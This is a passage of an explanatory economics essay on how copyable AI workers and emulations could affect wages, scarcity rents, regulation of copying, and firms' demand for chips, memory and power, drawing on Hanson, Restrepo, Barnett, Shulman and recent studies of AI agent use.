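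Output also rose. PyTorchKR reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025. To isolate the effect of agents, the study tracked 192 engineers who had adopted them and 74 who hadn't. Adopters added much more code after adopting them. The researchers also compared agent-written code with code the same engineer wrote by hand, in the same month and directory, and found no difference in how often somebody later deleted or reversed it.

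These results don't show what happens when a firm doubles its copies and changes nothing else. Anthropic's models improved during the study, and the company tripled in size within a year. Engineers also chose when to adopt agents, a limitation noted in the study. Those who started early may have been about to write more code anyway.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. If the remaining fifth is the agent's own work, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast agent would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast. An employee can fill the waiting time by running several sessions at once, but those sessions then compete for the same person's attention.

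Reading the agents' output is itself a problem. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. People in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, people in finance 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone.

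Employees responded by building tools to monitor agents and by having agents review each other. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of sessions devoted to this work rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Junior staff also fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and managers put more weight on judgement and independence when hiring.

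Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) summarises criticisms of the study that were first reported in the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report was written from the viewpoint of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had checked it. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon, and it published no raw data that others could use to repeat the analysis. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found it strange to describe human attention as a bottleneck.

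Hochstein points out that the study doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little if its operator can free the memory it was using, and much of what busy agents write may not be worth reading. The six-to-one ratio therefore measures how much agents ran, and is a much weaker measure of how much useful work they added.

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found smaller effects than Anthropic's study did, and it measured finished work as well as activity. It used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. But the number of finished tasks and projects barely changed, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

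Much of the gain disappeared in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms were completing fewer but bigger tasks, which would have hidden an improvement. Their figures for extra code are at the lower end of recent estimates, which include one by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). This is probably because the figures cover everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who hardly used them, so the effect on a frequent user is probably larger.

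## What happens to wages and profits when workers can be copied?

Chen and Stratton found that the firms they studied produced more code but hardly any more finished work, so those firms had little extra value to divide. When copies do finish more work, the extra value can go to customers, the workers, the firm that owns the digital mind, or whoever owns the chips. Hanson argued in 1994 that competition would leave the workers with very little of it.

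### Why pay falls

Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She has no opinion on whether the world needs more lawyers like her, but an investor offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. The copy doesn't need savings because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, as long as enough is left to live on.

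Suppose customers will pay $50 for an hour of a lawyer's contract work, and a copy of the lawyer costs $5 an hour to run. A copy that works 2,000 hours a year earns $90,000 more than it costs, so somebody will pay for another one. The new copy has to find customers who value the work slightly less, which lowers the price for every lawyer. At $40 an hour, one more copy still earns $35 an hour above its cost. Copying remains profitable until the price falls to about $5. Human lawyers who need more than that lose their work, even though the total number of lawyers, including copies, has grown.

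In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson splits the final wage into three parts. The largest is the cost of renting and running the hardware. The other two are the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore estimates that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, rather than to exactly that cost. That would allow pay of up to about $20 an hour in the example. He expects this to happen by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

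Most differences in pay between occupations would also disappear, because a copy of a brilliant lawyer needs no more hardware than a copy of an average cleaner. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer cleaners than they do today.

AI models receive no wages, but the same process lowers the price of their work. An owner starts another copy whenever customers will pay more than the running cost, and doesn't need the copy's consent.

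### Who gets the other $45?

The effect on wages and profits depends on whether firms can get more chips and whether they can get the model. Suppose that at $50 an hour, customers buy enough contract work to keep 1,000 copies working around the clock, and that each $5 cut in the price adds enough work for another 1,000. At $5 an hour, they buy enough for 10,000.

| Situation | Price of an hour's work | Copies at work | Total earned above running cost, per hour |
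|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can add chips and use the model | $5 | 10,000 | nothing |
| Chips exist for only 1,000 copies | $50 | 1,000 | $45,000, to chip owners |
| One firm owns the only good model, and chips are plentiful | $30 | 5,000 | $125,000, to that firm |

If manufacturers can build chips freely at a constant cost, firms keep adding copies until the price of an hour of work falls to $5. Customers get the whole benefit. They save $45 on each of the 1,000 hours they were already buying, and they buy another 9,000 hours that used to be too expensive.

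If the number of chips is fixed, the price stays at $50. Firms bid against each other for chip time until it costs $45 more than the running cost, and chip owners collect the $45 as scarcity rent. This gives firms a reason to buy chips, because a firm that owns its chips keeps the rent instead of paying it.

Adding chips lowers the rent on each chip but can raise the total rent. With enough chips to run 4,000 copies, the price is $35 and the rent is $30 an hour per copy, or $120,000 an hour in total.

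A firm that alone owns the best model can keep the price high even when chips are plentiful. At $30 an hour, it sells 5,000 hours of work every hour and makes $25 on each, for a total of $125,000. At $35 or $25, it would make $120,000. Some of the markup pays for making the mind. If the first mind cost $1 billion, the firm recovers the money in 8,000 hours, or about 11 months. If it loses its customers to a better model after three months, it has recovered only about $270 million.

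Even a rival with a less efficient model can limit the leader's markup. If the rival's model can do the same work but needs more compute, bringing the cost of an hour's work to $12, the leader can't charge much more than $12. The leader then makes about $60,000 an hour, less than half as much as before.

The market of late 2026 has some features of both kinds of scarcity, since demand for AI chips exceeds supply and few developers have models close to the best. When both the model and the chips are scarce, the developer and the chip owner have to bargain over the $45. Today's prices are therefore a poor guide to what digital work would cost after years of chip building and competition.

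Cheap digital work can also raise the price of other scarce things. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows in a model of a whole economy that automation increases total scarcity rent only if people spend less on the automated good. Suppose the cost of an hour's work falls from $50 to $5. If customers buy ten times as many hours, their spending stays the same. If they buy only four times as many, they save 60% of what they used to spend, and they may use it to bid up the price of something in fixed supply, such as land. Song also finds that compute continues to earn rent when computing capacity is the binding limit, as in the example with a fixed number of chips.

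### Refusing to be copied, or agreeing on a price

Hanson's argument that pay falls assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. He states both assumptions in a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced on the economics site Econlib.

Wages stay high only if nearly all workers refuse to be copied. If 998 of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse, copies of the other two can fill all 10,000 posts. If only one were willing, however, that lawyer could hold out for $30, like the firm with the only good model. Hanson's 1994 argument therefore depends on there being enough willing minds that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

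He also expects refusal to become rarer. Emulations that accept low pay can fill more jobs, so they make up more of each new generation, and investors would look for them because they are the most likely to repay their loans. Emulations that rarely copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the population and its wealth. Those that copy themselves just for pleasure would grow in number for a while and then run out of money.

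The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He meant this as a criticism of Hanson's portrait of emulations as ordinary humans, but it strengthens the wage argument, because such people are the least likely to refuse the work. AI developers can go further and train a model to accept it.

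An agreement on pay looks more promising, at least among copies of one person. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a contract in which a clan of such copies pays for a copy's training and marketing and takes a fraction of its wages. A copy that has signed can't accept a job that pays only its running cost, because it would have nothing left to give the clan.

A reader objected that a copy facing deletion would break the contract and work for less, and that one such defector could wipe out everyone's margin. Hanson answered that clans without these contracts would fail to recover their training costs and go bankrupt. This explains why a clan would want the contract, but not how it would enforce it against an escaped copy. Even a perfectly enforced contract only stops members of the same clan from undercutting each other. As long as other clans can do the same job, pay covers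 little more than training and running costs.

### Human wages may rise before they fall

So far the example has covered one occupation. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, extends the argument to the whole economy with a model in which computers first raise human wages and later reduce them. Output is

*Y* = *A* · *L*<sup>*α*</sup> · *K*<sup>*β*</sup> · *M*<sup>*γ*</sup>

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is ordinary capital such as factories, and *M* is ordinary computers. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input.

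At first, intelligent machines are too expensive to build. Ordinary computers make people more productive, so wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, intelligent machines become worth building, and investors divide their money between ordinary computers and intelligent machines until both earn the same return. From then on, a human can't earn more than a machine that does the same work, so wages fall along with the price of computers, halving every two years if that price does.

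Hanson uses exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumes that the population grows 1.5% a year and general technology improves 1% a year. In his model, output grows 4.3% a year before intelligent machines arrive and 45% a year afterwards, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth speeds up mainly because labour, which used to grow only as fast as the population, now grows as fast as investors can pay for machines.

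People might still want a human to serve them, perhaps for status. If jobs that only humans can do keep an exponent of 0.05, growth is slower, with a doubling time of 27 months, but human wages rise with world output. So the fall in wages depends on customers not caring much who does the work.

Jobs also differ in how well computers can do them. In a second version of the model, computers take over one type of job after another, and each job they take over makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. The shift to computers can still happen quickly. In Hanson's example, the human advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

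The speed of these changes depends on how fast computers get cheaper. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, show that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. With an 8% decline, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14% a year instead of 45%, and wages fall 8% a year. But those price figures are for ordinary processors, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster. Hanson's model also assumes that investors can build machines instantly and that the machines never wear out, so a real transition would probably take longer than four years.

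*Resolving the automation paradox*, a 2026 paper, suggests that average wages are still in the phase where further automation raises them, even as it reduces the share of national income that goes to workers. Pay could nonetheless fall in some sectors.

According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effects of an expansion of AI on wages and on labour's share of income depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from labour to AI when AI gets cheaper. The expansion reduces labour's share if the elasticity is above 1, but in the paper's main example it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. A copy that could do a person's entire job would be a perfect substitute, with an infinite elasticity.

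The AI models of late 2026 can do many tasks but not whole jobs, so they are well short of being copyable workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can persist even near full automation if better technology or more capital makes the remaining human work valuable enough.

### Could wages fall below what people need to live?

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence (the minimum a person needs to stay alive) within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He is considering AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work.

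His argument starts from diminishing returns. Suppose the exponents in the production formula are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for machines and buildings, and 0.1 for land. If copying increases the number of workers 1,000-fold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If machines and buildings also increase 1,000-fold, the wage falls by half, because the amount of land is unchanged. Better technology that doubled productivity would then return the wage to its original level.

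Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, since AI would also do research and help build factories. He doesn't expect that to last, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down again.

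In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labour becomes scarce. Copies can keep working at any wage that covers their hardware and energy, so wages can stay below what a human needs to survive. If enough copies compete for land and energy, food also becomes more expensive.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about total wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He agrees that a person's pay ends up tied to the cost of the compute that could do the same work, so the human lawyer in the example would earn no more than the $5 that an equally able copy costs. But he proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would have in an economy without AI.

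The proof uses a hypothetical case in which 1% of workers move to a zone without AI and keep producing as people did before AI. They would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to earn. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would increase total output. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages outside the zone can't be lower.

Restrepo acknowledges that this works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, the people in the zone have to outbid AI companies for it. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues find the gain to workers "much less assured", partly because materials, space and energy may stay scarce. They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers would start from an economy that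 is already partly automated. Barnett and Restrepo disagree mostly about how long land and energy would hold production back, and neither measures this.

Restrepo's result is about the total, so it is also consistent with large losses for some workers. If a shortage of compute limits automation, wages adjust gradually as workers move to tasks that aren't yet worth automating. But if the limit is a shortage of good algorithms, one advance can automate the last task that only people in a given occupation could do, and their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them. A lawyer whose pay falls from $50 to $5 isn't helped much when other people's wages rise, though cheaper goods would offset some of the loss.

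In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead predicts that wages will take a larger share of world income. These predictions differ less than they seem to, because Hanson counts emulations' earnings as wages, even though emulations spend much of that money on hardware.

Low wages need not mean poverty. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that people who owned a mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, could stop working and still get richer. Barnett mentions dividends, welfare payments and charity. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. All of these depend on who owns the chips and companies, or on governments willing to tax the owners. Without such a policy, a person whose only asset is the ability to work would have no protection.

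### The reply from comparative advantage

Many economists object that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than others would, even if they do it better. Noah Smith makes the best case for this objection in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. Suppose an AI can provide $1,000 worth of medical appointments with the same compute it would need to do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The owner of the compute would choose engineering. Patients would then go to a human doctor who provides $200 worth of appointments in an hour, even though the AI could provide five times as much value in that time.

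The doctor does well here because compute is scarce. Suppose manufacturers build so many chips that the value of that amount of compute falls to $5, in medicine as well as engineering. The doctor's appointment is still worth a fifth as much as the AI's, so it brings in $1. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and she is still better off trading than not. But eight appointments a day earn her only $8, and if food and rent cost $30 a day, she can't live on her wages. Barnett makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low.

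Smith replies that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for AI, so the compute never becomes cheap in this sense. That may be true for a long time, but it doesn't have to be true forever. In Restrepo's model, the real price of compute levels off while the economy keeps growing, so the wages tied to that price stop rising.

In the version of his essay reposted in 2026, Smith stresses that good pay depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, and he notes that chip factories keep getting more expensive to build. A shortage of energy does not qualify, because people need energy too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care that owners could use more profitably for something else. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

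### Minimum wages, rights and limits on copying

A minimum wage would stop the fall in pay if a government could enforce it. With a minimum of $20 an hour, customers in the example would hire 7,000 copies instead of 10,000. A firm that secretly ran a copy at its true cost would save $15 an hour, or about $131,000 a year if the copy worked around the clock. Hanson told io9 that a higher minimum would tempt more people to use hidden copies, and that enforcement might have to be draconian. The copies might take little space to hide, since one rack of 72 chips can run about 1,000 agents on a large open model.

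A minimum wage also helps workers only if they can keep the money. An emulation with legal rights could save the extra $15 or spend it on leisure. If the worker is an AI model that owns nothing, the law just sets a minimum price for its labor, and the $15 goes to the model's owner.

Other rights would raise the cost of running a copy. If a law gave every copy an hour of leisure at full speed for each hour of work, an hour's work would cost $10 to provide instead of $5, and competition would push its price down to that level. The copies would have better lives and there would be fewer of them, but they still wouldn't earn much beyond their costs.

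Freedom alone would change pay less than one might expect. Hanson observes that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, because the slave owner has little to take. This is true when chips are plentiful. When they are scarce, the $45 goes to the chip's owner, so a free emulation gets it only if she owns the chip she runs on.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They add that consent can't reliably protect such minds, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

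They also argue that governments would have to regulate copying if they wanted to keep a universal basic income. Shulman and Bostrom explained why in 2020. If a country pays each person $20,000 a year, and 99 digital minds for every person then qualify for an equal share of the same fund, each payment falls to $200. A human couldn't live on that, but it would run a copy for more than four years at a thousandth of normal speed. More copies could then claim a share.

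Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting copying through a quota of permits or by requiring anyone who makes a copy to post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs. The bond would prevent copies that can't support themselves, but it would do little to stop copies that earn enough to do so, which are the ones that lower wages.

A quota would hold wages up directly, with permits replacing chips as the scarce input. If a government issued 1,000 permits for digital lawyers, the price of an hour of their work would stay at $50 and each permit would be worth $45 an hour. That money would go to the public if the government auctioned the permits, or to the recipients if it gave them away.

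Hanson preferred a tax to a ban. A tax of $5 an hour on each copy would raise the price in the example from $5 to $10 and bring in $45,000 an hour from 9,000 copies. The government could pay this money to people who had lost their jobs. Hanson admitted that governments are often bad at identifying the losers, and that if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

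Enforcing any of these rules would require finding out what is running on privately owned computers. Hanson expects that regulating copying worldwide would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful, and imagine a digital inspector that examines everything on a computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memory of the rest. They concede that cryptography could make some activity easier to hide.

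Smith's proposed limit on data centres would probably be easier to enforce than a limit on copies, since a building full of chips is harder to hide than a file. Neither limit would work well in only one country. Customers could still buy the work from abroad at $5 an hour, and Hanson expects the few places that allow copying early to grow much faster than the rest.

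## Would cheap copying make a firm want more chips, power and land?

A firm that can copy a good worker will usually want more chips than a firm that has to hire people, because it can run a copy of that worker on every chip it buys. How many more depends on what customers will pay for the extra work and how much hardware each copy needs. The simplest case is a single firm that takes its rivals' behaviour as given.

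### Where the buying stops

A firm keeps buying chips until the last one earns only what it costs. Suppose a software company has enough work worth $50 an hour to keep 1,000 programmers busy, enough worth $45 an hour for another 1,000, and so on down in steps of $5. If a human programmer costs $45 an hour, including recruitment and training, the company hires 2,000. If a copy costs $5 an hour, including its chip, the company runs 10,000 copies.

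Hiring also takes time. If the company can recruit and train only 500 people a year, it needs four years to reach 2,000, and a computer earns nothing until someone is there to use it. With copies, the company can grow as fast as it can get chips.

The firm may still stop before 10,000 copies. It will stop sooner if it has to lower its price for every customer to sell more, which is why the firm with the only good model stopped at 5,000. It will also stop sooner if the copies run short of something else, such as people who have to approve their work.

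Carl Shulman puts figures on the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview from June 2024. He assumes AI can do everything skilled people can. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 at the time, and he thinks it does about as much arithmetic as a human brain. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. If one chip could do such work at $100 an hour, it would earn the price of a second chip in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous work.

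Buying at that pace would make chips more expensive, because manufacturers normally recover the cost of a factory over many years. TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover that $100 billion in a single year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the whole price of a chip rose by the same factor, to about $73,000, the buyer would earn it back in a month.

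The $100 is the least reliable number in this calculation, because competition pushes down the price of the work as firms add copies. At $5 an hour, a $30,000 chip would take 6,000 hours, or 250 days, to earn back its price, excluding electricity. Firms would still want to buy chips, but much less urgently.

### Could one firm rent everything?

The commenter who objected to *Counting AGIs* applied the stopping rule to an extreme case, in which only one company has a digital worker that can do any remote job. The commenter argued that this company would keep spending its profits on more chips until it had rented all the compute available.

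The essay had given two reasons to expect less. Rival AI companies would want the same chips, so a developer could count only on the hardware it had built for itself. And if a government controlled the model, it might refuse to run it on anyone else's machines for security reasons.

The commenter accepted that secrecy could hold a developer back, but expected this to last only a few months. The commenter did not see competition as an obstacle, because if two companies have equally good digital workers, they bid against each other for a cloud provider's chips, and the chips run digital workers whichever company wins. Competition therefore limits one firm's share without reducing total demand for chips.

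Another reader pointed out practical delays. Customers have to decide to spend money on the new workers, and cloud providers have contracts with existing clients, so ordinary customers might keep most of their chips in the first round of buying. The authors agreed that a developer would gain compute over time but weren't sure how quickly.

The commenter has the better argument about how much demand there would eventually be, and the replies are mainly about how long it would take to reach that level. But even a firm that could expand without delay would probably not rent everything, because its own bidding raises the rent. If the cost of running a copy rises from $5 to $25 an hour, the software company in the example stops at 6,000 copies instead of 10,000.

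The argument also depends on an AI worker that can do any remote job, which no AI company has yet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

### When copies need less hardware

Developers keep finding ways to run the same copy on fewer chips. This could reduce the number of chips a firm wants, or increase it by making digital work cheap enough for new uses.

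The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a price change. If a 1% price cut leads them to buy 1.5% more, the elasticity is 1.5. Demand is elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the elastic case in the 1860s. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) recounts his observation that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power led to so much more production.

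Let *c* be the compute needed for one worker-hour and *e* the elasticity. If the price of the work is proportional to *c*, customers buy a number of hours proportional to *c*<sup>−*e*</sup>. Total compute is the number of hours times *c*, so

total compute ∝ *c*<sup>1−*e*</sup>

If better software cuts the compute needed per hour, *c*, tenfold, total compute changes by a factor of 10<sup>*e*−1</sup>, where *e* is the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 3.2 times as many hours, but each hour needs a tenth of the compute, so the total falls to 32% of what it was. With an elasticity of 1, they buy ten times as many hours and the total stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 32 times as many hours and the total rises 3.2-fold.

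Smaller savings change total compute less. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, in a process led by people, rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. By the same formula, a 20% saving in compute would raise total compute by 12% if the elasticity were 1.5 and lower it by 11% if it were 0.5.

The formula assumes compute is the only cost. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes what companies do for themselves, adds the expected cost of mistakes. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $10,000 payment, the expected loss is $10, however cheap tokens become.

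Whether saving compute raises total demand for it depends heavily on compute's share of the cost of digital work. Suppose an hour of digital work costs $50, half of it for compute and half for mistakes and checking. A tenfold saving in compute lowers the price only to $27.50. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, customers buy about two and a half times as many hours, and total compute falls to a quarter of what it was. If compute were the entire cost, total compute would rise 3.2-fold. When compute is half the cost, even a small saving increases total compute only if the elasticity is above 2.

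Customers may also respond to cheaper tokens by having each copy think for longer, as *The Headless Firm* predicts. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models has no natural saturation point as long as more compute gives better answers. That is true of the models, but customers have budgets and often choose something cheaper than the best. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that nine tenths of the tokens used through OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, on a scale where the best model scored above 0.7.

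### How elastic is demand for AI?

Nobody has a good estimate for copies that can do whole jobs, because no such copies exist. The closest estimates are for cloud computing and AI tokens. Hull and Sattath collected the cloud figures in this table, and Demirer and colleagues estimated the last figure. The right-hand column applies the formula to a tenfold saving.

| What customers were buying | Elasticity | Total compute after a tenfold saving |
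|---|---|---|
| Public cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | 160% |
| Several types of rented cloud machine | 0.63 to 0.94 | 43% to 87% |
| Cloud machines, including spare capacity sold at a discount | about 0.5 | 32% |
| Tokens from one AI model sold by several companies | 1.1 | 130% |

The 2013 figure comes from Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*. They also found that buyers of whole servers hardly responded to price.

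The estimate for tokens is the most relevant, but it is probably too high for the market as a whole. Different companies sell the same open model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could hold model quality fixed while comparing how much customers bought from each company as its price changed daily. But when a customer switches to a cheaper seller, that seller's token sales rise while the world's total stays the same. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so its software caused part of the response to price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that short-run demand across the whole market is unlikely to be elastic. They leave open a larger effect over several years, since firms need time to decide what to use AI for.

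In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two new models, Terra and Luna, but kept a third model, Sol, at its list price, which allows a rough comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that use of Terra rose 5.6-fold with a discount of up to 60%, and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold with a discount of up to 90%. Use of Sol grew only 11%. Taken at face value, the figures for Terra and Luna give price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1.

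Those numbers are encouraging for a firm that sells tokens, but they are weaker evidence about total demand for compute, because three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers. Some customers may also have moved their purchases to OpenRouter to get the discount. The discount can't explain all of the growth, though, because average daily use of the two models rose another 38% over the six days after the promotion ended.

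Some people in the industry expected cheaper tokens to raise demand more than they have. Fortune (2026) reported in September that lower prices had not caused a rush of demand for the best models, and that the market was starting to price tokens like salt or wheat. By contrast, Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects demand for AI to be elastic because lower prices make new applications worthwhile, though this reasonable expectation is not a measurement.

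Shulman, looking further back, says that each doubling of compute raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is constant, revenue grows 1 − 1/*e* times as fast as quantity, so a fifth corresponds to an elasticity of 1.25. The true response to price was probably weaker, since people also bought more computing as they got richer.

He expects the fifth to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to do a larger share of all jobs. Arithmetic was useful for only a few tasks, so extra arithmetic soon lost most of its value. Doubling the whole workforce, by contrast, can double an economy's output once the economy has built the tools and buildings to match.

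The short-run elasticity estimates are close enough to 1 that efficiency gains alone might raise or lower compute purchases. The range of jobs that copies can do probably matters more. When a better model makes a new kind of work possible, customers want more hours of work at every price, so a firm needs more chips even if demand is inelastic.

### Buy now or wait?

A firm that wants more chips may still be better off waiting for the price to fall. Suppose a chip costs $100 today and will cost $70 next year, and borrowing $100 for a year costs $5. If the firm buys now, it will have spent $105 by the end of the year. If it waits, it will spend $70. Ignoring a year's wear, it has the same chip either way, so buying now makes sense only if the chip earns more than $35 during the year, after electricity and other running costs. In general, the chip has to earn more than

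price now + interest − price next year

For a $30,000 chip with the same percentages, the threshold is $10,500 a year, or about $1.20 an hour. If the chip earned Shulman's $100 an hour, the firm would lose far more by waiting than it would save. If competition had cut the chip's earnings to $1 an hour after running costs, the firm should wait.

The threshold also depends on what the firm expects chips to cost in the future. If the $100 chip will cost $110 next year, the firm gains $5 by buying it today, even if it leaves the chip unused until then. This would be aggressive acquisition in the sense of buying more than current production needs, and it can be profitable even if the firm has no rivals. It also requires a seller who doesn't expect the price rise, because one who did wouldn't sell the chip for $100 today.

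In May 2026, Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It expected tokens from large models to become more expensive as a result. Higher token prices would increase a chip's revenue this year and might also raise chip prices next year. Both effects would give a firm reason to buy chips early. But the demand figures combine small and large models, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain.

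Better software could strengthen or weaken the case for buying early. If an update lets each chip do twice as much work, the firm's existing chips improve as much as new ones. But if all other firms install the same update and demand is inelastic, the price of the work falls by more than half, and each chip brings in less revenue than before.

A firm that buys early also risks a collapse in demand. If the $100 chip is worth only $30 next year, buying it now costs $75 more than waiting, instead of $35. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley sees a risk of this kind in up to $300 billion of bonds. The borrowers built data centres before signing tenants, and they will be in trouble if token prices fall.

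### How large can one firm get?

So far we have assumed that the software company can run 10,000 copies as easily as ten. Real companies get harder to manage as they grow, and economists have long used this to explain why one firm doesn't do everything.

Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that a firm can grow only as fast as it can add managers who know the business. New managers learn from the existing ones, which takes time from both. If each experienced manager can train one newcomer in two years, a firm with 100 managers can have at most 200 two years later, however much money it has.

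If a firm could copy managers, this limit would almost disappear. A digital manager who already knew the company's products, staff and customers could become 200 managers in the time it takes to start the copies. The firm would then be short of chips instead of managers. Firms have not reached this point, since agents at Anthropic spent most of their session time waiting for a person. The copies would also learn different things from their first day at work, and keeping them informed about each other would take more compute as their number grew.

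In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every task on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier, agreeing on a contract and checking the result. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

Suppose a task takes $40 of work. Organising it inside the firm costs another $8, and arranging to buy it outside costs another $12, so the firm does it inside. If digital managers cut the cost of organising it from $8 to $4, the firm has a stronger reason to keep the task and take on similar ones. But agents can also compare suppliers, negotiate and inspect deliveries. If they cut the cost of buying outside from $12 to $3, the firm will buy the task outside and become smaller.

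Theory doesn't show which of these costs will fall further, and the answer may differ between tasks. A firm might keep work in-house when the copies need its private records. It might buy the work when an outside seller will accept responsibility for mistakes, though *The Headless Firm* points out that the seller has to include that risk in the price.

Whether a task is done inside or outside the firm hardly affects total demand for chips, because the copy that does the task needs hardware either way. But it greatly affects who owns the chips. If organising work inside a firm gets cheaper faster than buying it from other firms, a few very large firms might own most of the chips. If buying gets cheaper faster, many small firms might trade with each other and rent their computing by the hour.

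### From chips to memory, power and land

A firm that wants more copies also needs what their chips depend on, including memory. Shulman notes that today's chips can do a lot of arithmetic relative to how much memory they have. Holding one very large model in memory might take 1,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the first copy would need $30 million of chips, which would have enough processing power left to run a thousand copies or more. This upfront cost favours large firms, or cloud companies that rent the same chips to many small firms.

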